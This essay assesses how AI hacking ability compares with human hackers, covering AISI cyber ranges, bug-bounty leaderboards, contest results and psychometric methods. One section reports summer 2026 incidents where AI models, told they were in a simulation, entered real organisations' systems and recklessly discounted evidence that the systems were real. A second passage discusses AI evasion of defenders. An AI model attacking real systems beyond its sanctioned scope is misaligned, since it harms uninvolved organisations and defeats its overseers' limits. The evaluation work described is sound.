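Results from outside human competitions show abilities that the competitions don't test, but very few come with a human rank. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. AI agents have also got into real companies' systems, sometimes by accident. Nobody knows what share of human hackers could have done the same.

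### What a contest leaves out

In a Jeopardy CTF, the organisers choose the targets. A real attacker has to decide which organisation is worth attacking and then choose among perhaps thousands of its machines, and can waste days on a bad choice.

Contest players also know that every puzzle has a solution, so they can reasonably keep going after ten hours of failure. Someone who has searched a real program for that long may have been looking for a weakness that isn't there.

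Contests also score puzzles separately, which hides how much a small difference in reliability matters over a long attack. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each step and no retries would complete a 32-step attack 19% of the time (0.95^32). With a 99% chance at each step, it would complete the attack 72% of the time, although the two agents would score almost the same on separate puzzles. Real agents can retry, which narrows the gap.

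A Jeopardy contest has no defenders, so a clumsy attempt that would set off alarms in a company carries no penalty. An authorised exercise shows how much defenders matter. Human hackers from CISA, the US cyber defence agency, attacked two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation took the affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. The hackers eventually took control of the main Windows network at both, but a real intruder with the same skill would have lost the advantage of surprise only at the first.

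### AISI's earlier ranges

AISI's cyber ranges test whether an agent can carry out the long chains of steps that contests leave out, from first access to a final goal, without human help. The best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version also completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

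| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

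The figures for the two older ranges come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Rubrik (2026), a data security company, reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts rather than three, a difference that hardly matters with so few attempts.

These results depend on both the model and its budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes. AISI gave the stronger models up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, and found they were still making progress as the budget grew. It tested two older models only up to 10 million. A failed attempt may therefore mean that the agent ran out of tokens.

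Rubrik says The Last Ones range would take a human expert about 20 hours. That gives an idea of how much work the range involves, but a single estimate isn't enough to calculate a percentile.

In mid-2026 AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent could therefore complete The Last Ones in a way that any competent security team would have noticed.

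### Zero Energy

AISI intended Zero Energy to be a harder test. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Nobody planted an attack route for the models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit one by itself.

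The models had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI gave them that objective and nothing else, with no login details and no internet access, and switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports the time and cost of a typical success:

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
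| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Finding an unplanned route this way resembles a real attack much more than solving a puzzle does.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts show that the model is reliable on this network. If its true success rate there were 74%, it would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But all twelve attempts were on the same network, so they don't show how many other networks the model could break into.

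The test was easier than an attack on a well-run company. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI team was watching or responding. AISI also turned off one of Windows's built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked the most recent updates.

AISI also made a mistake in the set-up that gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is still meaningful because real networks contain plenty of configuration mistakes, but the test is better evidence of skill at moving through a network than at breaking into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two skills separately in the next version.

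The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This could have helped the models, because they had less to search, or hindered them, because they had no careless employees to exploit or forgotten old machines to attack.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could compromise "a more secure network without human help". This is a fairly clear criterion-referenced result, which measures the models against a set task rather than against people. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

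The model's five hours and the five months that AISI spent on the range measure different jobs, since the five months is how long people took to design, build and secure the network. Some coverage compared the two, including *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which gives both numbers near the top. AISI does not appear to have published any human attempts at Zero Energy, or any estimate of how long a human team would need.

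Both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, so their success rates have already reached the ceiling and the models differ there only in time and cost.

### Tests by companies

Private evaluators have tried other targets. Irregular, which ran the website tests with Wiz Research, built its FrontierCyber tests around real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model's success rates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol:

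| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard ones than on the easy ones. There may be too few challenges for these gaps to mean much. But the challenges that experts consider hard may also not be the ones that are hard for a model, in which case saying that a model "solves hard challenges" is less informative than it sounds.

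In Irregular's separate tests of evasion (avoiding detection), the success rate stayed at about 52% from one model to the next, although the newer model was much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses. A contest would have rewarded those gains without showing that evasion had not improved.

The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by what they achieved against a live environment. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos scored 80 and the next best model, Grok-4.5, scored 49. Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when given a stolen employee login, and it was the only model to break in without one. These results are useful for showing what each model can do, but the ranking compares models only with other models.

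Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th in that ranking with a score of 13, but its place changed when Booz Allen paired it with extra attack software. The article's title suggests that this cheap harness mattered more than the differences between models.

### XBOW on the HackerOne leaderboard

HackerOne's well-known leaderboard compares AI with humans on real systems. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for valid reports of weaknesses in the companies' products. HackerOne manages such programmes and ranks the participants. In June 2025 the start-up XBOW announced that its AI penetration tester had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard.

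In a bug bounty, unlike in a CTF, participants choose their own targets and don't know whether there is anything to find. But the companies have given them permission, so they have little need to hide, and they usually stop once they have demonstrated a weakness.

HackerOne ranks participants by reputation points. Participants gained seven points for a valid report, lost five for a report that the company rejected as not applicable, and received a bonus for a bounty that was large by that company's standards. Severity affected the score mainly through the bonus, because companies tend to pay more for serious weaknesses.

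A participant can therefore reach the top of the ranking with many moderate findings or fewer serious ones. In a hypothetical example, person A submits 200 valid medium-severity reports and earns 1,400 points. Person B finds ten critical weaknesses and earns 570 points, including a 50-point bonus for each. A ranks far above B, although a company might fear B more.

XBOW's score came largely from the volume of its reports, which Nico Waisman of XBOW put at nearly 1,060 in *The road to Top 1* (2025). Companies had fixed 130 of the reported weaknesses, accepted another 303 as valid, and marked 208 as duplicates and 209 as merely informative. Of the reports from the previous 90 days for which he gives a severity, 54 (about 6%) were critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low.

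First place on this leaderboard doesn't mean XBOW was a better hacker than everyone below it. The human participants chose how many hours to work, and few could have written a thousand reports anyway. XBOW also had help from its staff, who reviewed its reports before submitting them. The leaderboard covered only HackerOne users in one country who were active in that period.

The result still matters even though it rests on volume. Fifty-four critical reports in 90 days is a lot of serious findings, even allowing for some that companies later rejected. An attacker who could check a thousand products for common mistakes would be dangerous without finding anything brilliant. The leaderboard measures how much someone finds, which a CTF limits by having a fixed set of puzzles.

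### Flaws that nobody knew about

An AI that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software has found something that everyone who examined the software before it missed. This allows only a loose comparison with humans, because nobody knows how many people looked or how hard they tried, and people also find flaws that AI has missed.

In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, models try to find new weaknesses in real products. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges but none of the elite ones, which suggests that AI can now find such weaknesses regularly, but that some targets were still beyond this model.

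The effects also show in the number of security fixes. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech in which Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update. He said the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand such fixes in one month, and he credited AI with helping people find and fix weaknesses faster.

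These totals are only indirect evidence of AI's ability, because they include weaknesses that people found without AI and mix trivial faults with dangerous ones. A rise could also come from more people looking. But Irregular's controlled tests and the large number of repairs support the same conclusion, and together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. An attacker still has to turn the flaw into a working exploit, reach a system that contains it, and do something useful there before the owner installs the patch.

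### When tests reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases they got in using basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a separate case, an AI exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its Astra model, then unreleased, was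 not involved.

These incidents are unusually direct evidence that AI can attack real systems, since the organisations had not prepared for a test or planted anything. But they can't be used to rank AI against human experts, because no human hackers attempted the same systems under the same conditions, and there is no count of the systems that the models tried and failed to enter. The incidents also came to light because the models succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds.

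A beginner could have reused a password, so the incidents probably show the victims' carelessness more than the AI's skill. But they also show that an AI doesn't need to rank in the top 5% of human competitors to break into a real company, as long as enough companies make basic mistakes.

### When a contest rank is too high

A contest rank can overstate an agent's ability to attack an organisation that monitors its network. Suppose agent X can get through 90% of undefended networks and agent Y only 60%. A security team would stop X 80% of the time, because X's activity is easy to detect, but would stop Y only 20% of the time. Against defended networks, X would succeed 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2) and Y 48% (0.6 × 0.8), yet a contest without defenders would rank X higher.

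Nobody has published enough about stealth to say how large this error is for current models. ARTEMIS, the agent on Stanford's network, faced staff who had agreed to let the test continue, and Zero Energy had no staff. The available evidence suggests that current models are relatively weak at evasion. Irregular measured no progress on it, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports the NCSC's view that attacks like those on Zero Energy would probably be detectable.

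Detection helps only if somebody acts on it, though, and nobody acted at one of the two organisations that CISA attacked. The NCSC thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet the NCSC's basic standards. But it warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

### When a contest rank is too low

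A contest gives every entrant the same puzzles and counts each flag once, so its results don't measure how many targets an agent could attack. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, a hundred similar attacks would cost about $16,800 in model fees. They could also run at the same time. AISI's twelve runs of the model must have totalled well over 96 hours, but they all took place in the four days from 10 to 13 November, so some must have overlapped.

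A mediocre AI agent that would easily lose to a top human hacker in a contest could still break into more companies by attacking many more of them. In an invented example, the human attacks 20 companies a year and breaks into half of them, or ten. The agent breaks into only 2% of its targets, but its owner runs it against 5,000 companies, so it breaks into 100.

Attackers already seem to be benefiting from scale. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency said that AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The tools let attackers do familiar things more often but gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, so a percentile rank would barely reflect the change.

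Earlier that month, officials had said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses. Both statements can be true, since attackers could be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. It is too early to say how many additional attacks AI has caused.

The size of each error depends mostly on the target. An agent's contest rank probably makes it look more dangerous than it is to a bank whose security team responds within minutes. The rank hardly matters for a small company with old software and nobody watching, because a mid-ranked agent may be good enough to break in and can attack thousands of such companies at once. The NCSC expects freely downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, which would let many more people launch attacks on that scale.

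## Can one percentile describe an uneven set of skills?

A single percentile describes an AI's hacking well only if hacking is close to a single ability and the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Both are roughly true, but with large exceptions. Two AI systems with the same percentile can have opposite strengths, and an attack that needs several skills can fail because of the weakest one.

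### One ability and one order of difficulty

The Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing, spells out what a single rank assumes. It gives each competitor one number for ability (θ) and each task one number for difficulty (b). The chance that the competitor solves the task is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A competitor whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One more point of ability raises the chance to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to eleven AI agents it tested on repairing vulnerable software.

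If each puzzle were equally difficult for everyone, a puzzle that was harder than another for students would also be harder for an AI. An AI with more ability than a human team would then have a better chance than that team on every puzzle, whatever the subject, so readers could learn almost everything worth knowing from its rank.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that comparisons between people and language models are valid only if the test has this property, and that researchers should check for it first. The formal condition is

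F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the scores on the test's questions, ξ for the underlying ability, g for the group and F for the distribution of scores. Among test-takers with the same ability y, knowing which are human and which are AI should not help anyone predict their answers. A forensics puzzle would fail this condition if, among humans and AI systems of equal overall ability, 80% of the humans solved it and only 20% of the AI systems did.

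Sühr and colleagues are mainly worried about traits such as intelligence and personality. They compare giving an AI a human test to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which may show a number although the robot has no pulse. This objection applies less to a hacking contest, because a captured flag is a real success whether a human or an AI captured it. But a reader still needs measurement invariance to infer that an AI with 19 flags can do whatever else a human team with 19 flags could do.

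Personality tests work badly on language models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk-preference tests to 56 language models and compared the results with those of large human samples. Between 81% and 90% of the variation between models came from a tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question. In humans the figure was 9% to 16%. This bias can't affect a CTF, because a flag is either right or wrong.

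Tests of knowledge and reasoning are a closer comparison. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues gave six chatbots a chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken (*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*). The chatbots' average score was only slightly higher than the students', but the two groups often found different questions hard. The table shows results for four of the 22 questions and the average across all 22.

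| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 20 | 55% | 100% |
| Average of all 22 | 71% | 76% |

A teacher who saw only the averages would probably assume that the chatbots were about as good at chemistry as the students, and would be wrong about questions 6 and 17.

Zeinfeld and colleagues then compared students and chatbots that had done equally well on the rest of the test. One of their two statistical methods flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions as working differently for the two groups, along with 10 of the 40 questions on a university entrance exam. The other method flagged more. The chatbot group was rather artificial, since it consisted of 20 runs of each chatbot, and half the chatbots were older versions. Both tests also contained figures and images, which may have caused problems for some chatbots,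 as graphical interfaces did for ARTEMIS on Stanford's network.

Other research also finds that difficulty for models only partly matches difficulty for people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that language models preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but the extent varies widely between subjects and tests. *RIDE* (2025) ran 35 models on 2,000 mathematics problems and found that their error rates departed from the difficulty levels people had assigned.

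No one appears to have published a test of measurement invariance for hacking puzzles, although contest organisers have the data to run one. They also wouldn't have to rate everyone on a single scale. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier model by Gor and colleagues that estimated several skills at once for 155 people and about 70 AI systems.

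### Claude in seven competitions

Anthropic's 2025 competition results are a useful historical profile because the company entered one model family, Claude, in very different events and reported them all. Two were part of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which student teams defend a network against live human attackers. The other five were puzzle contests.

| Date in 2025 | Contest | Field | Claude's result | Top x% |
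|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | CCDC Western qualifier (defence) | 28 teams | 10th | 36% |
| 7–17 March | picoCTF, aimed at high-school students | 10,460 teams | 297th, 32 of 41 challenges | 3% |
| 14–16 March | AI vs. Humans | 161 teams | 30th, 19 of 20 | 19% |
| 28 March | CCDC Western regional (defence) | 9 teams | 6th | 67% |
| 4 April | PlaidCTF | Expert-level; about 70% of teams solved nothing | No challenges solved | – |
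| 12–14 April | DEF CON qualifier | Many of the world's best teams | No challenges solved | – |
| 24–26 June | Airbnb's invitation contest | About 180 technology company teams | 39th, 15 of 30 | 22% |

Anthropic sums up Claude's results as "often placing in the top 25% of competitors", which it did in three of seven events. Its best result, at picoCTF, was in the top 5% even when counting only the 6,533 teams that solved at least one challenge.

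No single percentile could describe this record, and an average of the seven would be worse. At PlaidCTF Claude captured no flags, tying with roughly 70% of teams, which gives it a percentile rank of about 35 if ties count as half. In the regional defence contest it kept a network running under attack for two days and beat three of the eight other teams, a percentile rank of 38. The two ranks are nearly equal even though Claude achieved far more in the defence contest.

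But a single overall ability can also produce an uneven record when the puzzles vary in difficulty. The five puzzle contests fit this explanation quite well, since Claude was strong on easy sets of puzzles, middling on harder ones and helpless on the hardest. Anthropic says Claude "usually struggled on the same tasks as other competitors", as it did with the one puzzle it missed in AI vs. Humans.

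The defensive contests are better evidence of a separate skill, since keeping services running for hours is a different job from solving a puzzle. But neither contest tested Claude and the human teams on equal terms. In the qualifier, attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the human teams, and Anthropic's staff had mistakenly given it an outdated tool. In the regional contest, only the human teams had to defend physical devices such as security cameras.

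Some of Claude's failures don't fit on any human scale of difficulty. It never managed to log on to one server that showed every visitor an animated aquarium drawn in text. The animation filled Claude's limited working memory, the harness summarised it for a fresh copy of Claude, and the fresh copy lost track of the task. A person would have ignored the animation, so nobody setting a contest would think to rate that server as hard. During a qualifier, Claude also drifted into "quasi-philosophical rumination" and stopped working.

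### NeuroGrid by skill level, difficulty and subject

The most detailed comparison by subject comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest that Hack The Box ran in November 2025. Human-only and AI-augmented teams attempted the same 36 challenges on separate scoreboards. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* analyses the 958 human-only and 120 AI-augmented teams that attempted at least one challenge. Of these, 441 human-only and 87 AI-augmented teams solved at least one.

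The AI side's solve rate was 3.2 times the human rate across the whole field. The advantage shrank among better teams:

| Teams compared on each side | AI solve rate ÷ human solve rate |
|---|---|
| All that attempted a challenge | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |

The figure of 3.2 depends heavily on the method. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. In an invented contest with two puzzles, 80% of teams on each side solve the first, while 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve the second. The ratios are 1 and 5, so the average is 3, although the AI teams solve only about 5% more puzzles overall. Hack The Box also reports that, among teams with at least one solve, AI-augmented teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, which is a ratio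 of only 1.7.

Hack The Box interprets the shrinking advantage as a sign that AI helps weaker teams most. That is plausible, but some of the shrinkage would occur anyway because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges. If the best human teams solve 60%, AI-augmented teams can solve at most 1.67 times as many. The top 5% of 120 AI-augmented teams is also a small sample of only six teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* calls the data "controlled", but the teams chose their own group, so the two groups may also have differed in skill and effort.

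The AI side's advantage was 2.40 on the very easy challenges, peaked at 3.89 on the medium ones and fell to 2.97 on the hard ones. Under the Rasch model, however, the ratio of a stronger competitor's chance of success to a weaker one's should keep growing as tasks get harder. For abilities of 1 and 0, it is about 1.5 on a task of difficulty 0 and about 2.3 on a task of difficulty 2. The fall on hard challenges therefore suggests that something besides their general difficulty made them hard for AI. But a few outstanding human teams could also have caused the fall by raising the human solve rate mostly on the hard challenges.

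The breakdown by subject is the most uneven:

| Subject | AI solve rate ÷ human solve rate |
|---|---|
| Secure coding | 5.15 |
| AI security, blockchain | Roughly 4 to 5 |
| Reverse engineering | 2.17 |
| Coding | 2.09 |
| Forensics | 1.68 |
| Cryptography, web, binary exploitation | Between 1.68 and 5.15 |

Hack The Box says that the strongest human teams were near parity with AI in coding and reverse engineering, and attributes this to creativity. It is hard to be sure, because each subject had only about four challenges, and one unusual puzzle could move a subject far up or down the table.

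The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-augmented team solved 32. Every AI-augmented team failed to solve the same three challenges. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), written by the entrant who finished fifth on the AI side, lists them as a hard blockchain challenge and two in binary exploitation (exploiting faults in compiled programs), one of which Hack The Box had rated only medium. The AI side had one of its largest leads in blockchain, so even a separate percentile for each subject would have hidden its failure on the hard blockchain challenge.

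0ca's agents solved the hard web challenge but not the easy one, which other AI teams solved. 0ca suspects that the agents struggled with binary exploitation partly because the debugger's long output used up the model's working memory. If so, a better harness could close the gap without any change to the model.

CAI, the agent that had come 20th in AI vs. Humans, finished first among the AI teams. Veas Chavez and colleagues call its performance "nothing short of dominant", but they are describing its lead over other AI teams. A rematch against the best humans working without AI may no longer be possible, because 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 contest had agent accounts.

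### The same percentile with opposite strengths

AI systems with the same percentile rank can have different skills. In an invented contest, 20 puzzles are about getting into a network and 20 are about moving through it once inside. Three AI systems each solve 24 of the 40. Of the 100 human teams, 70 solve fewer than 24 and 30 solve more, so all three systems have a percentile rank of 70.

Suppose a real attack needs both skills, one after the other. Suppose also that each system gets one try at each stage, and that its chance of passing a stage equals its solve rate on the matching puzzles.

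| System | Getting in | Moving through | Percentile rank | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 25% | 70 | 24% |
| Y | 25% | 95% | 70 | 24% |
| Z | 60% | 60% | 70 | 36% |

System Z succeeds 50% more often than X or Y, although the contest ranks all three equally. The weakest stage limits the success rate, so X can't complete more than 25% of its attacks, however good it becomes at getting in. Raising its strong skill from 95% to 100% adds about one percentage point to its success rate, while raising its weak skill from 25% to 50% doubles the rate to 48%. A contest would also reward the second improvement more, but only with five extra puzzles solved, compared with one for the first.

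Systems with opposite strengths can also be combined. An attacker who used X to get in and Y to move through the network would succeed about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), far more often than either system's rank would suggest. A person skilled at the second stage could replace Y. A lopsided system may therefore be more dangerous than an even one with the same percentile.

The limit applies only to attacks that need the weak skill. If a company has left a password where anyone can find it, Y doesn't have to be good at getting in and will succeed about 95% of the time, while X will still succeed only 25% of the time. The two systems therefore pose very different risks to that company despite having the same rank.

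Their equal rank also depended on the mix of puzzles. With 30 puzzles about getting in and 10 about moving through, X would solve about 31 and Y about 17. Sühr and colleagues point out the same problem in MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test for AI, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average favours models that know law because it gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry, though nobody chose that weighting.

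### Does the average still track progress?

A defender of percentiles could reply that AI skills tend to rise together, so a rough average still shows how fast AI is improving, and that today's weak spot usually disappears within a year or so. There is good evidence that the skills tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variation in their scores. An earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, put the figure at 65.6%. The figure for human intelligence tests is typically 40% to 60%, so by this measure AI models are, if anything, more even than people.

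But that comparison makes the models' skills look more even than they are, because researchers pool old models with new ones. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which by itself creates a strong general factor. He therefore split the models by period. The factor's share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models that specialised in reasoning. These groups contained only eight and four models, and Krakauer calls his conclusions provisional. If he is right, an average describes how models improve over the years well, but is less useful for comparing today's models with one another.

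Weak spots often disappear quickly. 0ca points out that the best Claude model's score on Cybench rose from 20% to 86% in ten months, and Claude Mythos Preview reached the maximum score a few months later.

*CWE-bench*, from November 2026, tested eleven agents on 250 tasks covering ten classes of software weakness. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues planted vulnerabilities in real open-source software and asked the agents to find and repair them, without saying what or where they were. The four best agents solved between 64% and 67% of the tasks on an average attempt. The best score in each class ranged from 58%, for mistakes about which requests to trust, to 80%, for cryptography and secrets. These scores are far more even than Claude's record in 2025, which supports the idea that gaps between skills close.

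The four leaders still had different strengths. GPT-6 Astra came fourth overall but had the sole lead in three classes, as many as Claude Opus 5.5, which came first. Some of that must be luck, since each class has only 17 to 40 tasks and the rankings of four nearly equal agents would vary between classes by chance. Results on individual tasks are stronger evidence of different strengths. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed in all four of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra repaired 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The best single agent repaired 198 of the 250 tasks at least once, while the top three together repaired 226.

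These are defensive tasks that no humans attempted, so they can't show where AI is weak compared with people. They also leave out skills an attacker needs, such as avoiding detection. Irregular measured no progress in that skill, which a rising average would have hidden.

The defence of percentiles therefore works for a general claim, such as that AI has become much better at hacking since 2025, but not for a claim about a particular skill, which is the kind a bank or a regulator usually needs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class of weakness instead of one number. Contest organisers could similarly publish a percentile for each subject, but they would need more challenges in each. With four challenges in a subject, as at NeuroGrid, a team can get only five different scores, so hundreds of teams would tie.

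## Do solve times and skill levels make better human yardsticks?

Solve times and skill levels are better than percentiles for tracking an AI's progress. A third measure, uplift (how much more a person can do with the AI than without it), is better for judging how many more people could carry out an attack. But all three depend on which humans the researchers choose, and especially on whom they count as an expert.

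| Measure | What it reports | Weakness of percentiles it removes | Weakness it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | How long people need for tasks the AI solves half the time | Teams that solved nothing can't improve the result | Somebody must choose whose time counts |
| Skill level | How often the AI solves tasks thought to need a given amount of experience | The result doesn't depend on who enters a contest | Somebody must judge what an expert can do |
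| Uplift | How much better people do with the AI than without it | The humans' own use of AI is under control | The result depends on which people take part |

### How to fit a time horizon

A time horizon is the human working time of tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The research non-profit METR developed the measure for software tasks, and other researchers have applied it to hacking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes three steps:

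1. Estimate how long a human expert takes to complete each task.
2. Run the AI on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time.
3. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same shape as the Rasch model, with human time in place of difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β shows how steeply the AI's success falls as tasks get longer. An invented agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 would have these chances:

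| Human time for the task | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 73% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 27% |
| 4 hours | 12% |

The same agent's 80% horizon is only 23 minutes, so it makes no sense to compare one study's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon.

The human times are harder to determine than the curve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original study, explains that METR timed skilled people on 170 tasks and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. A geometric mean gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average does. For times of 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the geometric mean is 40 minutes and the ordinary average is about 47.

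Leaving the people who failed out of solve times makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people try a task, two finish in three hours, and three are still stuck when time runs out after eight. It counts as a three-hour task, even though most of the group couldn't do it in eight.

A time horizon avoids two problems with percentiles. Teams that solve nothing raise an AI's percentile, but they can't affect its horizon because they have no solve times. The human field also sets no maximum for a horizon. ARTEMIS could have risen only one more place at Stanford, but its horizon could have kept doubling as long as someone supplied longer tasks.

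### Palisade's one hour

Petrov and Volkov made an early estimate for hacking, using data from Cyber Apocalypse in March 2025. They concluded that AI could solve challenges that took people about an hour. For each challenge, the clock started when a participant first downloaded the files or started the target software, and stopped when they submitted the flag.

It is unclear which humans the one-hour estimate describes. The abstract and main text refer to a median CTF participant, but the caption of the chart showing the estimate refers to the top 1% of human teams. That would be about 40 teams if we count only those that solved anything, or about 80 if we count all that registered.

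According to the appendix, Petrov and Volkov followed Hack The Box in using the median participant's time, but they also had to decide how large a share of the top teams to count as experts. The hour may therefore be the median time within the top 1%. If so, the abstract probably understates the AI's ability, because a typical participant would need longer than an hour for the same challenges.

Petrov and Volkov also recalculated the horizon with different shares of the top teams, and report that the estimates "maintain a similar order of magnitude". This makes a huge error unlikely, but estimates of a similar order of magnitude can still differ threefold. If horizons double every five months, that difference is equivalent to about eight months of AI progress.

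Recorded solve times are also a crude measure of effort. If a player downloads every challenge on the first evening and solves them one at a time, the recorded time for the last one will include meals, sleep and work on all the others. Four teammates who spend an hour on one challenge put in four hours of work, but it may be recorded as one.

The abstract says that AI agents can "reliably" solve challenges that take humans an hour or less. But the measure is a 50% success rate, so an agent fails half the time on one-hour challenges, and few people would call that reliable.

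### The fastest team's time

Cybench, the benchmark of 40 contest puzzles, measures a puzzle's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took in the original contest. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. When Cybench came out in 2024, the best agents working without hints could solve only puzzles with first solve times of up to 11 minutes.

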